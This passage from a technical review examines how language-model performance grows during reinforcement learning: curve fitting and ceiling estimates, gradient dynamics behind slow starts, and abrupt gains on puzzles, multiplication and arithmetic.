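They found that a model's loss at the end of pre-training predicted its pass rate after RL, and that models pre-trained on more tokens improved faster. To test these relationships, they left out each run in turn and predicted it from the others, using only the model's size and amount of pre-training. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points. But for at least half the runs, the prediction was less accurate than a flat line at the run's own average. The researchers explain that some pass rates hardly changed during training, so even a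 small error looked large by comparison. The method predicted the level of a model's pass rate better than how that rate changed during training.

When they left out all the 680-million-parameter runs, the largest in the analysis, the typical error rose to 4.8 points. It was below 2 points when they left out any one of the smaller sizes. Leaving out the largest size is a more relevant test for forecasting, because a developer usually wants to predict a model larger than any yet trained.

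The 20-million-parameter models did train for long enough to give usable ceiling estimates. Across ten runs, the fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pre-training loss had higher ceilings. A linear fit on pre-training loss accounted for 90% of the variation. The models were the same size and went through the same later stages, so the difference came from how much pre-training they had. A low ceiling in RL may therefore reflect a weak starting model more than a poor RL recipe. However, ten runs at one size are not much evidence, and the researchers estimate that finding the ceilings of larger models would take about ten times as much RL compute per run.

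In a smaller experiment outside chess, the researchers applied RL to versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text. As in chess, versions with lower pre-training loss had higher pass rates after RL, and versions with more pre-training had steeper lines.

Meta reports straight lines for a much larger system, Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. On the training problems, both the pass rate and pass@16 grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks that were not in the training data. The rise in pass@16 suggests the model was not just becoming more reliable on a shrinking set of problems. Meta gives no equation for the lines and reports no test of whether early steps predicted later ones, so the curves show smooth growth over one run but do not rule out a later ceiling.

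Meta describes a less smooth change in the length of the model's reasoning, which it calls a phase transition. Training rewarded correct answers but penalized long reasoning. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then began to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its solutions again while improving further. Accuracy can therefore rise smoothly even when the way the model reaches its answers changes markedly.

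### Two curves on the same runs

Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid and the straight line most directly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems in one run, and on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems in another. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Three of their five test sets covered mathematics, one programming and one planning. None was a held-out part of the training set, so this was a harder test of prediction than those of Khatri and colleagues or Tan and colleagues.

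Up to step 200, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. The paper reports an R² above 0.99 "on average", which appears to mean the fit to the average score across the tests. For individual tests, R² ranged from about 0.85 to 0.99.

After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its performance. The sigmoid better predicted the mixed run's average score and its results on the mathematics and planning tests. For both runs, predictions were less reliable in programming and planning than in mathematics.

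It is not clear that the programming problems caused the bend. There was only one run of each kind, and the mixed run had already improved more by step 200, going from 14% to 46% on AIME 2024, compared with 33% for the mathematics-only run. It may have been further along a similar curve. Doubling the compute is also a modest extension on a logarithmic axis, so the mathematics-only curve could still have bent later.

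For the mathematics-only run, the best sigmoid for one mathematics test, MATH500, had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. The best sigmoid for the programming test, LiveCodeBench, had the same ceiling and a midpoint above a million GPU-hours. Neither ceiling is a credible forecast of where the model would stop improving, because 200 steps are too few to estimate it.

For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted ceiling was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200, so the first fit left room for about 12 more points of improvement and the second for about 1. The units are not interchangeable because responses grew longer during training, so later steps took more GPU-hours. On AIME 2024, where the mixed run was already close to its fitted ceiling, the two estimates were 46.6%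 and 45.8%.

### Why both curves can fit

Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why a sigmoid and a straight line can both fit well. In their simplified model of reasoning, each attempt begins by choosing a strategy, then uses it to produce an answer. Training raises the probability of choosing a strategy that works. Suppose this probability rises from a to b over the part of training being fitted. They prove that some sigmoid and some straight line each approximate performance over that period with an error of at most a constant times (b − a)². For short enough periods, halving the change in probability cuts this limit on the error to about a quarter.

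The proof depends on strong assumptions. There is only one training problem, and elapsed training time stands in for compute. The model has already stopped getting better at carrying out its strategies, so only its choice among them changes. It is as likely to choose one working strategy as another, and as likely to choose one failing strategy as another. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is vanishingly small, and what the model learns from the training problem helps on the test problems. Real runs use thousands of problems, and a model may get better at choosing strategies and at carrying them out at the same time.

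The paper is inconsistent about how accurate the approximations are. The main text puts the limit on the error below 1% when the probability rises by up to 30 percentage points. But in an appendix example where it rises from 65% to 95%, the limits are 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the straight line. The actual errors could be smaller than these limits. The theorem also allows the fitted ceiling to differ from the level that performance eventually reaches, so a good fit over a short period doesn't guarantee a correct ceiling.

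### Estimating a ceiling from early data

The difficulty follows from the sigmoid formula itself. When compute C is far below the midpoint, the formula is approximately

R(C) ≈ R_0 + (A − R_0) · (C/C_mid)^B

The ceiling A and the midpoint C_mid affect this expression only through the ratio (A − R_0)/C_mid^B. If the steepness B is 1, doubling both the total gain A − R_0 and the midpoint barely changes the early part of the curve. The table shows two invented curves with a steepness of 1 that start at 20%.

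| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, midpoint 8,000 | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 1,000 | 24.4% | 24.7% |
| 2,000 | 28.0% | 28.9% |
| 4,000 | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| 16,000 | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| 64,000 | 55.6% | 84.0% |

The curves are less than a point apart at 2,000 GPU-hours, which is within the usual variation between repeated runs, but 28 points apart at 64,000. More frequent testing early in the run would reduce the noise, but training for longer is the reliable way to tell the curves apart. Khatri and colleagues could estimate a ceiling because their runs had made most of their gains by the end of the fitted data.

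A fit can therefore establish a curve's shape over the range of the data, and sometimes a little beyond it. It can establish a ceiling only once performance has begun to level off.

Researchers cannot fit the shape of a curve before performance begins to rise. For example, two sigmoid curves could both go from 0% to 100% with a steepness of 4 but have midpoints of 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. At 1,000 GPU-hours, the first gives a pass rate of 0.01% and the second a rate ten thousand times lower. In 16,000 attempts, the first would be expected to produce one or two successes and the second almost certainly none. A straight line fitted to either result would predict almost no progress.

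Averages can leave out such problems altogether. The chess researchers excluded the hardest puzzles from their overall pass rates because the models rarely solved them. If a model had suddenly learned to solve those puzzles later in training, none of the fitted lines would have shown the rise.

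## Why does learning from rewards start slowly and then speed up?

Learning from rewards starts slowly because a model learns from the contrast between successful and failed attempts, and a model that almost never succeeds has few successes to compare with its failures. As successes become more common, the model learns more from each update, which makes success more common still. Near mastery, failures become rare and progress slows again. In a simple mathematical model of one ability, the length of the slow start depends on both the training method and the initial success rate.

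### One ability, one number

Suppose a language model solves a certain kind of problem with probability p and otherwise fails. Training does not change p directly. It changes the network's parameters, which produce scores, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With two outcomes, the difference between their scores is the log-odds of success:

z = ln(p/(1 − p))

The log-odds of a probability p, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), are 0 at p = 50%, 2.2 at 90% and −6.9 at 0.1%. A small change in z changes p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. Raising z by 1 takes p from 50% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.27%.

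The simplest training method, the plain policy gradient, moves z in proportion to how much the average reward would rise if z rose slightly. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is p, so

dz/dt = p(1 − p)

where t is the amount of training in arbitrary units. To get the growth of p, multiply by p(1 − p) again:

dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²

The factor appears twice because rare success slows learning in two ways. The gradient is weak, so z hardly moves, and a given movement in z hardly changes p.

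GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a very large group. The division makes rare successes count for more:

dz/dt = √(p(1 − p))

dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this law for the chance of failure. The equation is the same because swapping p and 1 − p leaves p(1 − p) unchanged. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) also finds that GRPO changes the size of the gradient from p(1 − p) to its square root.

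A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, not its parameters. This cancels the weakness of the gradient, so z moves at a constant speed:

dz/dt = 1

dp/dt = p(1 − p)

The last line is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing toward a limit. It is the two-outcome case of the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which an option spreads at a rate proportional to how far its reward exceeds the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) showed that a natural gradient applied to softmax probabilities follows the replicator equation.

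### From 0.1% to mastery

The table gives the time each equation needs when success starts at p = 0.001, or 0.1%.

| Method | Growth of p | From 0.1% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | [p(1 − p)]² | 1,013 | 13 |
| GRPO, very large groups | [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) | 63 | 5.3 |
| Natural gradient | p(1 − p) | 6.9 | 2.2 |

A higher learning rate would shorten both times in any given row of the table by the same factor, so the useful comparison is between the two times in each row. With the plain gradient, reaching 50% takes 76 times as long as going from 50% to 90%. The ratio is 12 with GRPO and 3 with the natural gradient.

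With the plain gradient, the model's pass rate stays below 10% for 97% of the time it takes to reach 90%. On a plot, that would look like a long plateau followed by a jump. With the natural gradient, the share is 52%, and the plot would show an ordinary S-curve for the same ability. How sudden the rise looks therefore depends partly on the method.

With the plain gradient, most of the delay comes from the first few doublings of the success rate. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 500 units of time, the next doubling about 250 and the one after that about 125. With the natural gradient, each of these doublings takes about 0.7. Starting at 0.01% instead of 0.1% raises the time to reach 50% to about 10,000 with the plain gradient, 200 with GRPO and 9.2 with the natural gradient.

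The differences nearly disappear when the model starts moderately good. From 20%, the plain gradient takes 6.5 units to reach 50% and GRPO takes 3.0. In each case, this is about half as long as the climb from 50% to 90%. This may be why Khatri and colleagues saw similar performance whether or not they divided advantages by the standard deviation. Their model could already reason before RL began, so their comparison provides little evidence about abilities that start near zero.

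Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, study a harder case, in which there are more than two possible actions and the inferior ones can have different rewards. If a poor action dominates at the start, the plain gradient can be exponentially slow to escape it, and can even make the best action less likely at first. Mei and Osband instead weight each update by the action's advantage multiplied by how improbable the action was. In an idealized version of this method, the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the initial imbalance.

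The natural gradient's logistic curve differs from the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fitted. On the logistic curve, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a constant factor with each additional unit of training, whereas on the fitted sigmoid, the ratio of gain achieved to gain remaining grows by a constant factor with each doubling of compute. The equations for a single ability explain why learning can speed up, but not why an average over thousands of problems follows the fitted sigmoid.

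They also lead to 100% success. Rad and colleagues show that a penalty for moving away from the starting model makes success settle below 100%. But Khatri and colleagues used no such penalty, so their ceilings of around 61% must have another cause, such as problems on which the model never makes progress.

### From a slow start to a random wait

The equations describe the average update over an unlimited number of attempts, while a real group may have only 16. At p = 0.001, a group has a 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%, chance of containing at least one success. The other 98.4% of groups contain only failures, so the model learns nothing about the task from them.

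If all 48 problems in each of Khatri and colleagues' batches required this ability, a batch would contain an average of 0.76 groups with a success, and 46% of batches would contain none. If only one problem per batch required it, the first success would take 63 steps on average, though about 5% of runs would reach it within 3 steps and about 5% would take more than 187.

Early luck compounds because a success raises p, which tends to bring the next success sooner. Two runs with identical settings can therefore leave the plateau at very different times, even if their curves look alike once they rise. Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift, the chance changes in gene frequencies that are largest in small populations. The typical fluctuation is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves it.

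Small groups also remove much of GRPO's speedup over the plain gradient. At p = 0.001, dividing by the true standard deviation would give each success an advantage of about 32. But a group with one success in 16 has an observed pass rate of 6%, so GRPO gives that success an advantage of only √15, or about 3.9. When p is far below 1/16, the average update is about 3.9 times that of the plain gradient and shrinks at the same rate as success becomes rarer. With groups of 16, the average updates imply that going from 0.1% to 50% takes about 270 units, compared with 63 using the true standard deviation.

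*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for MaxRL, a method that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. In theory, this multiplies a problem's weight by 1/p, or 1,000 in the example. With groups of 16, the multiplier cannot exceed 15, however rare success is.

If p is exactly zero, the model never succeeds, so learning never begins. Softmax does not produce exact zeros, but a tiny probability has the same effect in practice. If p is one in a billion, a run with 768 attempts per step would need about 1.3 million steps to produce one success on average.

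An unreliable scorer makes the start even slower. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, then at p = 0.001 it rewards about ten failures for every real success. In Rad and colleagues' equations, this slows GRPO's initial progress by a factor of about 3, because the false successes raise the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of scoring errors by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 12.8% to 20.8% with correct rewards, and to 18.6% when the scorer accepted 20% of wrong programs and rejected 10% of right ones. It barely changed with random rewards. The results support the prediction that errors slow learning as long as the scorer favours correct programs. The experiment does not test the slow start, because the model could already solve some of the problems.

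### Evidence that weak gradients matter

Before GRPO existed, Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) that the average gradient for a problem approaches zero as the standard deviation of its reward does, even when the average reward is far from its maximum. They also analysed a simplified linear model in which the time RL needs to learn a correct answer is at least on the order of 1/s², where s is the initial standard deviation. At p = 0.001, 1/s² is about 1,000, in line with the 1,013 units in the table.

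Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers, takes time on the order of only ln(1/s) in the same setting. In the one-ability model, it raises the log-odds of success at a rate of 1 − p, which is almost 1 when success is rare. The success rate rises from 0.1% to 50% in 7.9 units of time because training doesn't depend on the model first finding a correct answer.

A lack of successful samples could explain a slow start even if weak gradients played no part. To separate these causes, Razin and colleagues used three small classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the average gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels for each example. Then, for some examples, they rewarded a label outside that set. Supervised training quickly reached a high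 reward on these examples, but RL failed to do so in a reasonable time, even though exact gradients had removed the sampling problem.

The same problem occurs in language tasks. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, RL alone gave the small language model T5-base an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Higher learning rates did not help, because they enlarge every question's update and leave the neglected questions just as far behind. A supervised phase with only 1% of the examples and 40% of the training steps was enough for RL to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after the full phase.

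These experiments used older, smaller models and a method without GRPO's division, so the numbers do not carry over to current systems. The mechanism still applies, and it is one reason to train a model on worked examples before RL.

### What GRPO would do with perfect updates

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO in rounds. The analysis assumes that each round finds the best possible policy for GRPO's objective, given the chance of success in the round before. In terms of log-odds, the result is

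z_n = z_0 + 1/(β √(p_(n−1)(1 − p_(n−1)) + ε))

Here z_n is the log-odds after round n, z_0 the log-odds at the start, β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. The added term is always positive, so if the chance of success settles at a fixed point, it ends higher than it started.

This recursion has no slow start because the added term is largest when success is rare. With β = 0.1, a single round raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The plateau therefore comes from optimizing GRPO's objective with small gradient steps and limited samples, not from the objective itself.

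A strong penalty can make the recursion unstable. With β = 5 and a starting chance of success of 0.1%, the chance jumps to 35%, falls to 0.15%, rises to 14%, and falls again to 0.18%. Once success is common, the reward term is too weak to keep it common, and the penalty pulls the model back toward its starting point.

Mroueh compared the theory with a real run, training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 21% to 37.5% in one epoch. Pass rates on some problems quickly approached 100%, others oscillated, and those that started at zero hardly changed.

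The run used β = 0.1, at which the recursion predicts near-certain success on almost any problem with a measurable chance of success. Problems with a zero pass rate may explain part of the shortfall, but the final score of 37.5% suggests that the real updates were far from ideal. The theory also leaves out clipping, which limits each update in GRPO. It is more useful for showing what success rate training could reach than how quickly training would reach it.

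### Changing which problems learn fastest

Decugis and colleagues extend the one-ability equation to many training methods by adding a weight, c(p), that depends on the problem's pass rate:

dz/dt = c(p) · p(1 − p)

A constant weight of 1 gives the plain gradient, which moves the log-odds fastest on problems with a pass rate p of 50%. Multiplying that gradient by 1 − p moves the peak to 33%, so the model learns harder problems relatively faster. With MaxRL's weight of 1/p, the log-odds move at a speed of 1 − p, the same as in supervised training, as long as the groups are large enough.

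They tested this equation while training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base to fix bugs in real software. They measured each problem's log-odds before and after a period of training, then fitted a straight line across the problems. A slope of 1 would mean that easy and hard problems gained equally, and a slope above 1 would mean that easy problems gained more. For the plain gradient, the equation predicted a slope of 1.19, and the fitted slope was 1.23. At the fitted slope, two problems whose log-odds started 4 apart would end about 4.9 apart.

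That is good quantitative evidence that the equation describes how progress on problems of different difficulty compares. It is weaker evidence about a plateau near zero, because the fit pools many problems and does not follow any single ability from its first success.

Their own method, FADE, adjusts the weight during training. It concentrates on problems near the current average pass rate, so the emphasis shifts from harder to easier problems as the model improves. It also gives failures more weight when the model's outputs become too uniform. The main experiment trained models on competitive programming and tested them on LiveCodeBench v6. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

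| Training | Pass rate | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| Plain gradient | 37.4% | 62.5% |
| Fixed emphasis on harder problems | 40.3% | 66.0% |
| FADE | 40.7% | 68.2% |

The larger gain in pass@100 fits the theory, because that measure gives more credit for problems the model solves only occasionally. On a 32-billion-parameter model, FADE's lead over the plain gradient was smaller, at 1.1 points in pass rate and 1.6 in pass@100. The reported margins of error cover variation between samples from one trained model, not variation between training runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

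Giving hard problems more weight also has drawbacks. Their updates are noisy because they rest on very few successes, and some of the problems may be faulty or too hard for the model to solve. In the software experiment, the share of groups in which all eight attempts failed stopped falling after 200 steps, at about 24%.

### Where the one-ability model fails

The largest simplification is that each ability improves only through its own successes. In a real network, all abilities share the same parameters. In Decugis and colleagues' software experiment, the pass rate rose from 44% to 77% on tasks the model never trained on, and from 44% to 74% on training tasks. Most of the improvement on any one problem therefore came from updates on others. An ability with a 0.1% success rate may improve before its own first success, and *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*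 (2026) shows in theory how progress on easier tasks can shorten the plateau on harder ones.

Shared parameters can also make training on one task hurt performance on another. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to respond in one of two personas, each about half the time. The "Alice" persona answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the "Bob" persona did the reverse. RL on questions labelled A made the model choose Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. The choice of persona behaved much like the single number in the equations, but its effect on other tasks depended on what else the persona did.

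The equations measure training in updates, but the time each update takes depends on response length, so a change in length can stretch or shrink the plateau on a plot against GPU-hours. Length also affects p. A model may start solving a problem because it reasons for longer, or start failing because its reasoning no longer fits within the token limit.

Some training methods add a bonus for exploration, often by rewarding more varied outputs. If there were only two possible outcomes, this bonus would push p toward 50% even before the first success. But a language model can give far more wrong responses than right ones, so extra variety may only lead it to fail in more ways. When Razin and colleagues added such a bonus on NarrativeQA, the average training reward fell from 0.10 to 0.08 at the weakest setting and to 0.01 at the strongest.

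Partial credit lets a model learn from a group of attempts even when none of them succeeds. If some programs in a group pass three of ten tests and the rest pass none, the better programs receive positive advantages. Sun and colleagues used partial credit in this way to start training on puzzles with a pass@128 of zero. But partial credit helps only if the attempts that earn it are steps toward a full solution. A program that always prints the same answer may also pass a few tests, and rewarding it could lead the model away from the ability it needs to pass every test.

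## Where has RL training produced abrupt gains?

The clearest abrupt gains have come from narrow families of artificial problems, such as programming puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls. In the best-documented case, a puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues, a small model with a pass@128 of zero (no correct solutions in 128 attempts per problem) eventually reached near-perfect scores. Whether such a jump happens depends heavily on the reward, the mix of training problems and the starting model. Researchers disagree about whether the model gains a new ability or becomes reliable at something it could already do on rare occasions.

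### The DELTA puzzles

Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a collection of programming problems, to test whether RL can teach a model something it could not do before. The main experiment uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that accept or reject robots according to the colours on the strip of tape each robot carries.

To make sure no model had seen the solutions in pre-training, they invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles. The language has only two kinds of working part. A puller removes a colour from the front of the tape and sends the robot to a place that depends on the colour. A painter adds a colour to the end of the tape.

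The family they studied most closely, called HAS, asks for a factory that accepts any tape containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. It has 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 attempts in all. They compared three ways of rewarding the model:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail only | No progress |
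| Share of tests passed | Early progress, then a stall after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of attempts fully correct |
| Share of tests passed, then pass/fail | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps after the switch, then an abrupt rise to nearly 100% |

With only the pass/fail reward, all the attempts in each GRPO group got the same score. Partial credit made the scores differ, but a factory can pass many tests without following the puzzle's rule. If 0.01% of attempts succeeded, the model would produce one complete solution every 13 steps on average.

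After this warm-up, complete solutions were still rare, but training with the pass/fail reward could build on them. A success rate of 0.5%, for example, would give about four complete solutions per step. The model may have been improving throughout the plateau, since going from 0.01% to 0.5% is a fiftyfold increase that hardly shows on a plot running from 0 to 100%. The growth equations for a single ability also imply that most of the waiting time is spent in these early doublings.

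Sun and colleagues report that 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 processors, so the 450-step wait would take about 32 hours.

They tried two ways to shorten the period before the jump. The first saved successful attempts and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. The second showed the model which tests it had failed and let it continue writing. This also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often stuck to its original wrong solution.

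Training on easier puzzles first could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were well chosen. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model almost completely mastered HAS when the intermediate puzzles involved matching colour patterns. Its pass rate on HAS stayed low when they instead involved treating the colours as binary digits and checking whether the resulting number was large enough.

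### Repeats and failures

Sun and colleagues saw the same plateau followed by a jump when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the pattern-matching puzzles and on bouncing-ball simulations. They also saw it when they trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on HAS, so the effect is not limited to one model or one kind of task.

In the pattern-matching run, performance collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles. An abrupt gain can therefore be temporary, and to keep it, a developer would need to save a copy of the model or stop training before the collapse.

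On PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose slightly and then levelled off, while the share of complete solutions stayed at zero. The successful HAS run would have looked much the same before its jump.

Sun and colleagues changed only the data, the model and the scoring between experiments, and their listed settings use the same random seed each time. Their results therefore don't show how much the length of a plateau varies between runs that differ only in their random seed. The variation could be large, because early progress depends on a few lucky successes.

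### Performance on new problems

A jump on training problems could come from memorizing solutions. To test for this, Sun and colleagues had the model write programs that calculate a bouncing ball's position at a given time. The training set had 6,000 basic problems in six families, each with one complication, such as a rotating box or gravity. The starting model could already solve some of them, so they used a pass/fail reward from the beginning.

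Even so, the pass rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200. The run lasted 300 steps, so the rise took at most about 100. They then tested the model on problems it had not trained on:

| Test problems | Pass rate after RL |
|---|---|
| Same families, basic difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same families, easy | 50–75% |
| Same families, medium | 15–50% |
| Same families, hard | Under 10% |
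| Two complications combined | 60–70% |
| Special cases with a different kind of motion | Near zero |

"Easy" here means one level above basic. The result for combined complications is the most impressive, because the model trained on each complication separately and had almost never solved the combinations before RL. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining them is easier in programming than in mathematics, since a programmer can join pieces of simulation code without a new idea.

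The special cases used starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever. Solving them requires noticing a regularity absent from the training problems, and RL made almost no difference on these cases. The jump gave the model a method that it could adapt and combine, within limits.

### Why gaps in difficulty can cause plateaus

In DELTA, related puzzles helped the model solve harder ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* develops a mathematical theory of this effect. Its main result is that a model trained on a mixture of problems improves steadily when difficulty rises in small steps, but stalls and then jumps when the gaps in difficulty are large.

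The theory uses a task like following a list of directions. The model starts in a known position and must carry out L moves in order. It already knows how to make any single move, but it has to learn to find the next move on the list. It gets a reward of 1 if its final position is correct and 0 otherwise.

If the model gets each move right with probability s, it gets all L moves right with probability s^L. The theory gives nearly the same formula, plus a small term for lucky guesses. The table shows the effect for lists of three lengths.

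| Success on each move | 5 moves | 15 moves | 45 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.5% | 0.00001% |
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 10% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 64% |

When accuracy on each move rises from 90% to 99%, the success rate on 45-move problems rises from 0.9% to 64%. Gradual improvement in the underlying skill can therefore produce a jump on long problems.

The amount the model learns from problems of length L is proportional to

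s^L · (1 − s)

The first factor is tiny for long problems until s is high. The second shrinks as s approaches 1, because there is little left to improve. The model therefore learns mostly from short problems at first, and this raises s enough to make long problems learnable. If the next length is only a few times longer, the model starts learning from it while still learning a lot from the short problems. If it is much longer, the model has almost mastered the short problems before it can learn from the longer ones, and learning is very slow in between.

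The theorems make this precise for a training set in which each length is R times the one before. They measure the plateau from the point where the model reaches 99% on one length to the point where it reaches 1% on the next. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the plateau for large R is proportional to

(L_max/η) · d^(C − 1)

and for moderate R it is at most proportional to

(L_max/η) · d^((1 − C/(C + R))·C − 1)

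Here L_max is the maximum length, η is the learning rate, d is the number of possible positions, and C is a constant that reflects how well the model has learned the individual moves. With C = 4 and R = 4, the exponent of d falls from 3 to 1, so the plateau is about 10,000 times shorter when d is 100. This is only an illustration, because the theorems apply to very large d.

The theorems give the same limit on the time the model needs to go from 1% to 99% on a new length, whether R is large or moderate. Small steps in difficulty shorten the wait before the rise but don't necessarily make the rise more gradual. The theory also doesn't give a specific value of R at which steady progress turns into jumps, since "large" means that R grows with the size of the problem.

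In a small experiment, the researchers first trained a one-layer network on one problem length at a time. It learned 5-move problems but made almost no progress on 15-move or 45-move problems. When they mixed all three lengths, progress on the shorter problems carried over to the longer ones. When they mixed only 5-move and 35-move problems, performance on the 35-move problems stayed near zero for the whole run. This matches the predicted plateau, but the jump that was predicted to follow it did not appear.

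### Multiplication with real language models

The same researchers then trained two language models to multiply numbers, measuring difficulty by the number of digits. They used GRPO with eight attempts per problem and a reward for the exact answer. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and they tested the models every 25 steps on 200 problems of each length.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but it stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base succeeded when trained on numbers of a single length, whether four, five or six digits, and its skill carried over to numbers with up to nine digits.

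They then compared mixtures with small and large gaps:

| Model | Small gaps | Large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 digits | 3, 6 and 9 digits |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6 and 10 digits | 4, 10 and 18 digits |

With small gaps, the models learned the lengths one after another, each starting to improve soon after the one before, and made some progress on the longest. With large gaps, the models plateaued for a long time before improving on the next length, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

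The comparison is more convincing for the smaller model, because both of its mixtures end at nine digits and the large-gap mixture gave nine-digit problems a third of the training, compared with a seventh in the other mixture. For the larger model, the large-gap mixture also contained much harder problems, so the failure at 18 digits might have nothing to do with gaps. As in the small experiment, the results support the prediction of long plateaus better than the prediction that a jump will follow.

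Both the theory and these experiments equate difficulty with length, which is too simple. In DELTA, two intermediate families of similar difficulty had very different effects on HAS. A training set could therefore contain problems at every level of difficulty and still lack the ones that teach the right skill.

### Abrupt changes in the starting model

A different kind of jump appears when researchers apply the same RL training to successive versions of a model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its earlier training. They gave each one 500 steps of RL on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either correct or random rewards.

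After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither kind of RL improved the model much. After 3,896 billion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems before RL, but RL with correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points. Accuracy before RL was a poor predictor of the gain. Two other copies of the model started at 3.5%, but the best runs with correct rewards raised one to 8.5% and the other to 55%.

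Random rewards produced an even more abrupt change. They raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points when applied to the model at the end of pre-training, and by 26.8 points when applied after another 5 billion tokens, about 0.1% more training. Most of the 26.8-point average gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended with accuracies between 59% and 77.5%.

Those 5 billion tokens came from the start of mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, including material aimed at particular tasks. The change in data may therefore explain the jump better than the small amount of extra training does. The effect also did not last. Across twelve copies from mid-training, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points.

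Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the model must have been drawing on something it had already learned. Mao and colleagues tested whether the later copy gained more only because it produced better attempts to learn from. When they trained both copies on identical attempts with identical random rewards, the later copy still gained 4.5 points against the earlier one's 0.6 on one set of attempts, and 13.7 against 2.9 on the other.

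In another test, they replaced the word problems with meaningless strings of tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. A large gain after RL can therefore come from making the model use knowledge it already has.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known early example of an apparent jump was the "aha moment" that DeepSeek described in January 2025. During RL, its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero began pausing partway through a solution to reconsider its approach and start again. Many readers took this as a sign that RL had created the ability to reflect.

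Later work found similar behaviour in models that had not been through RL. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* sampled 2,048 answers from a base model on the hardest problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The correct answers the researchers picked out tended to be long and included reflection. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also describes evidence that base models already have internal representations related to backtracking. On this view, RL mainly teaches a model when to use them.

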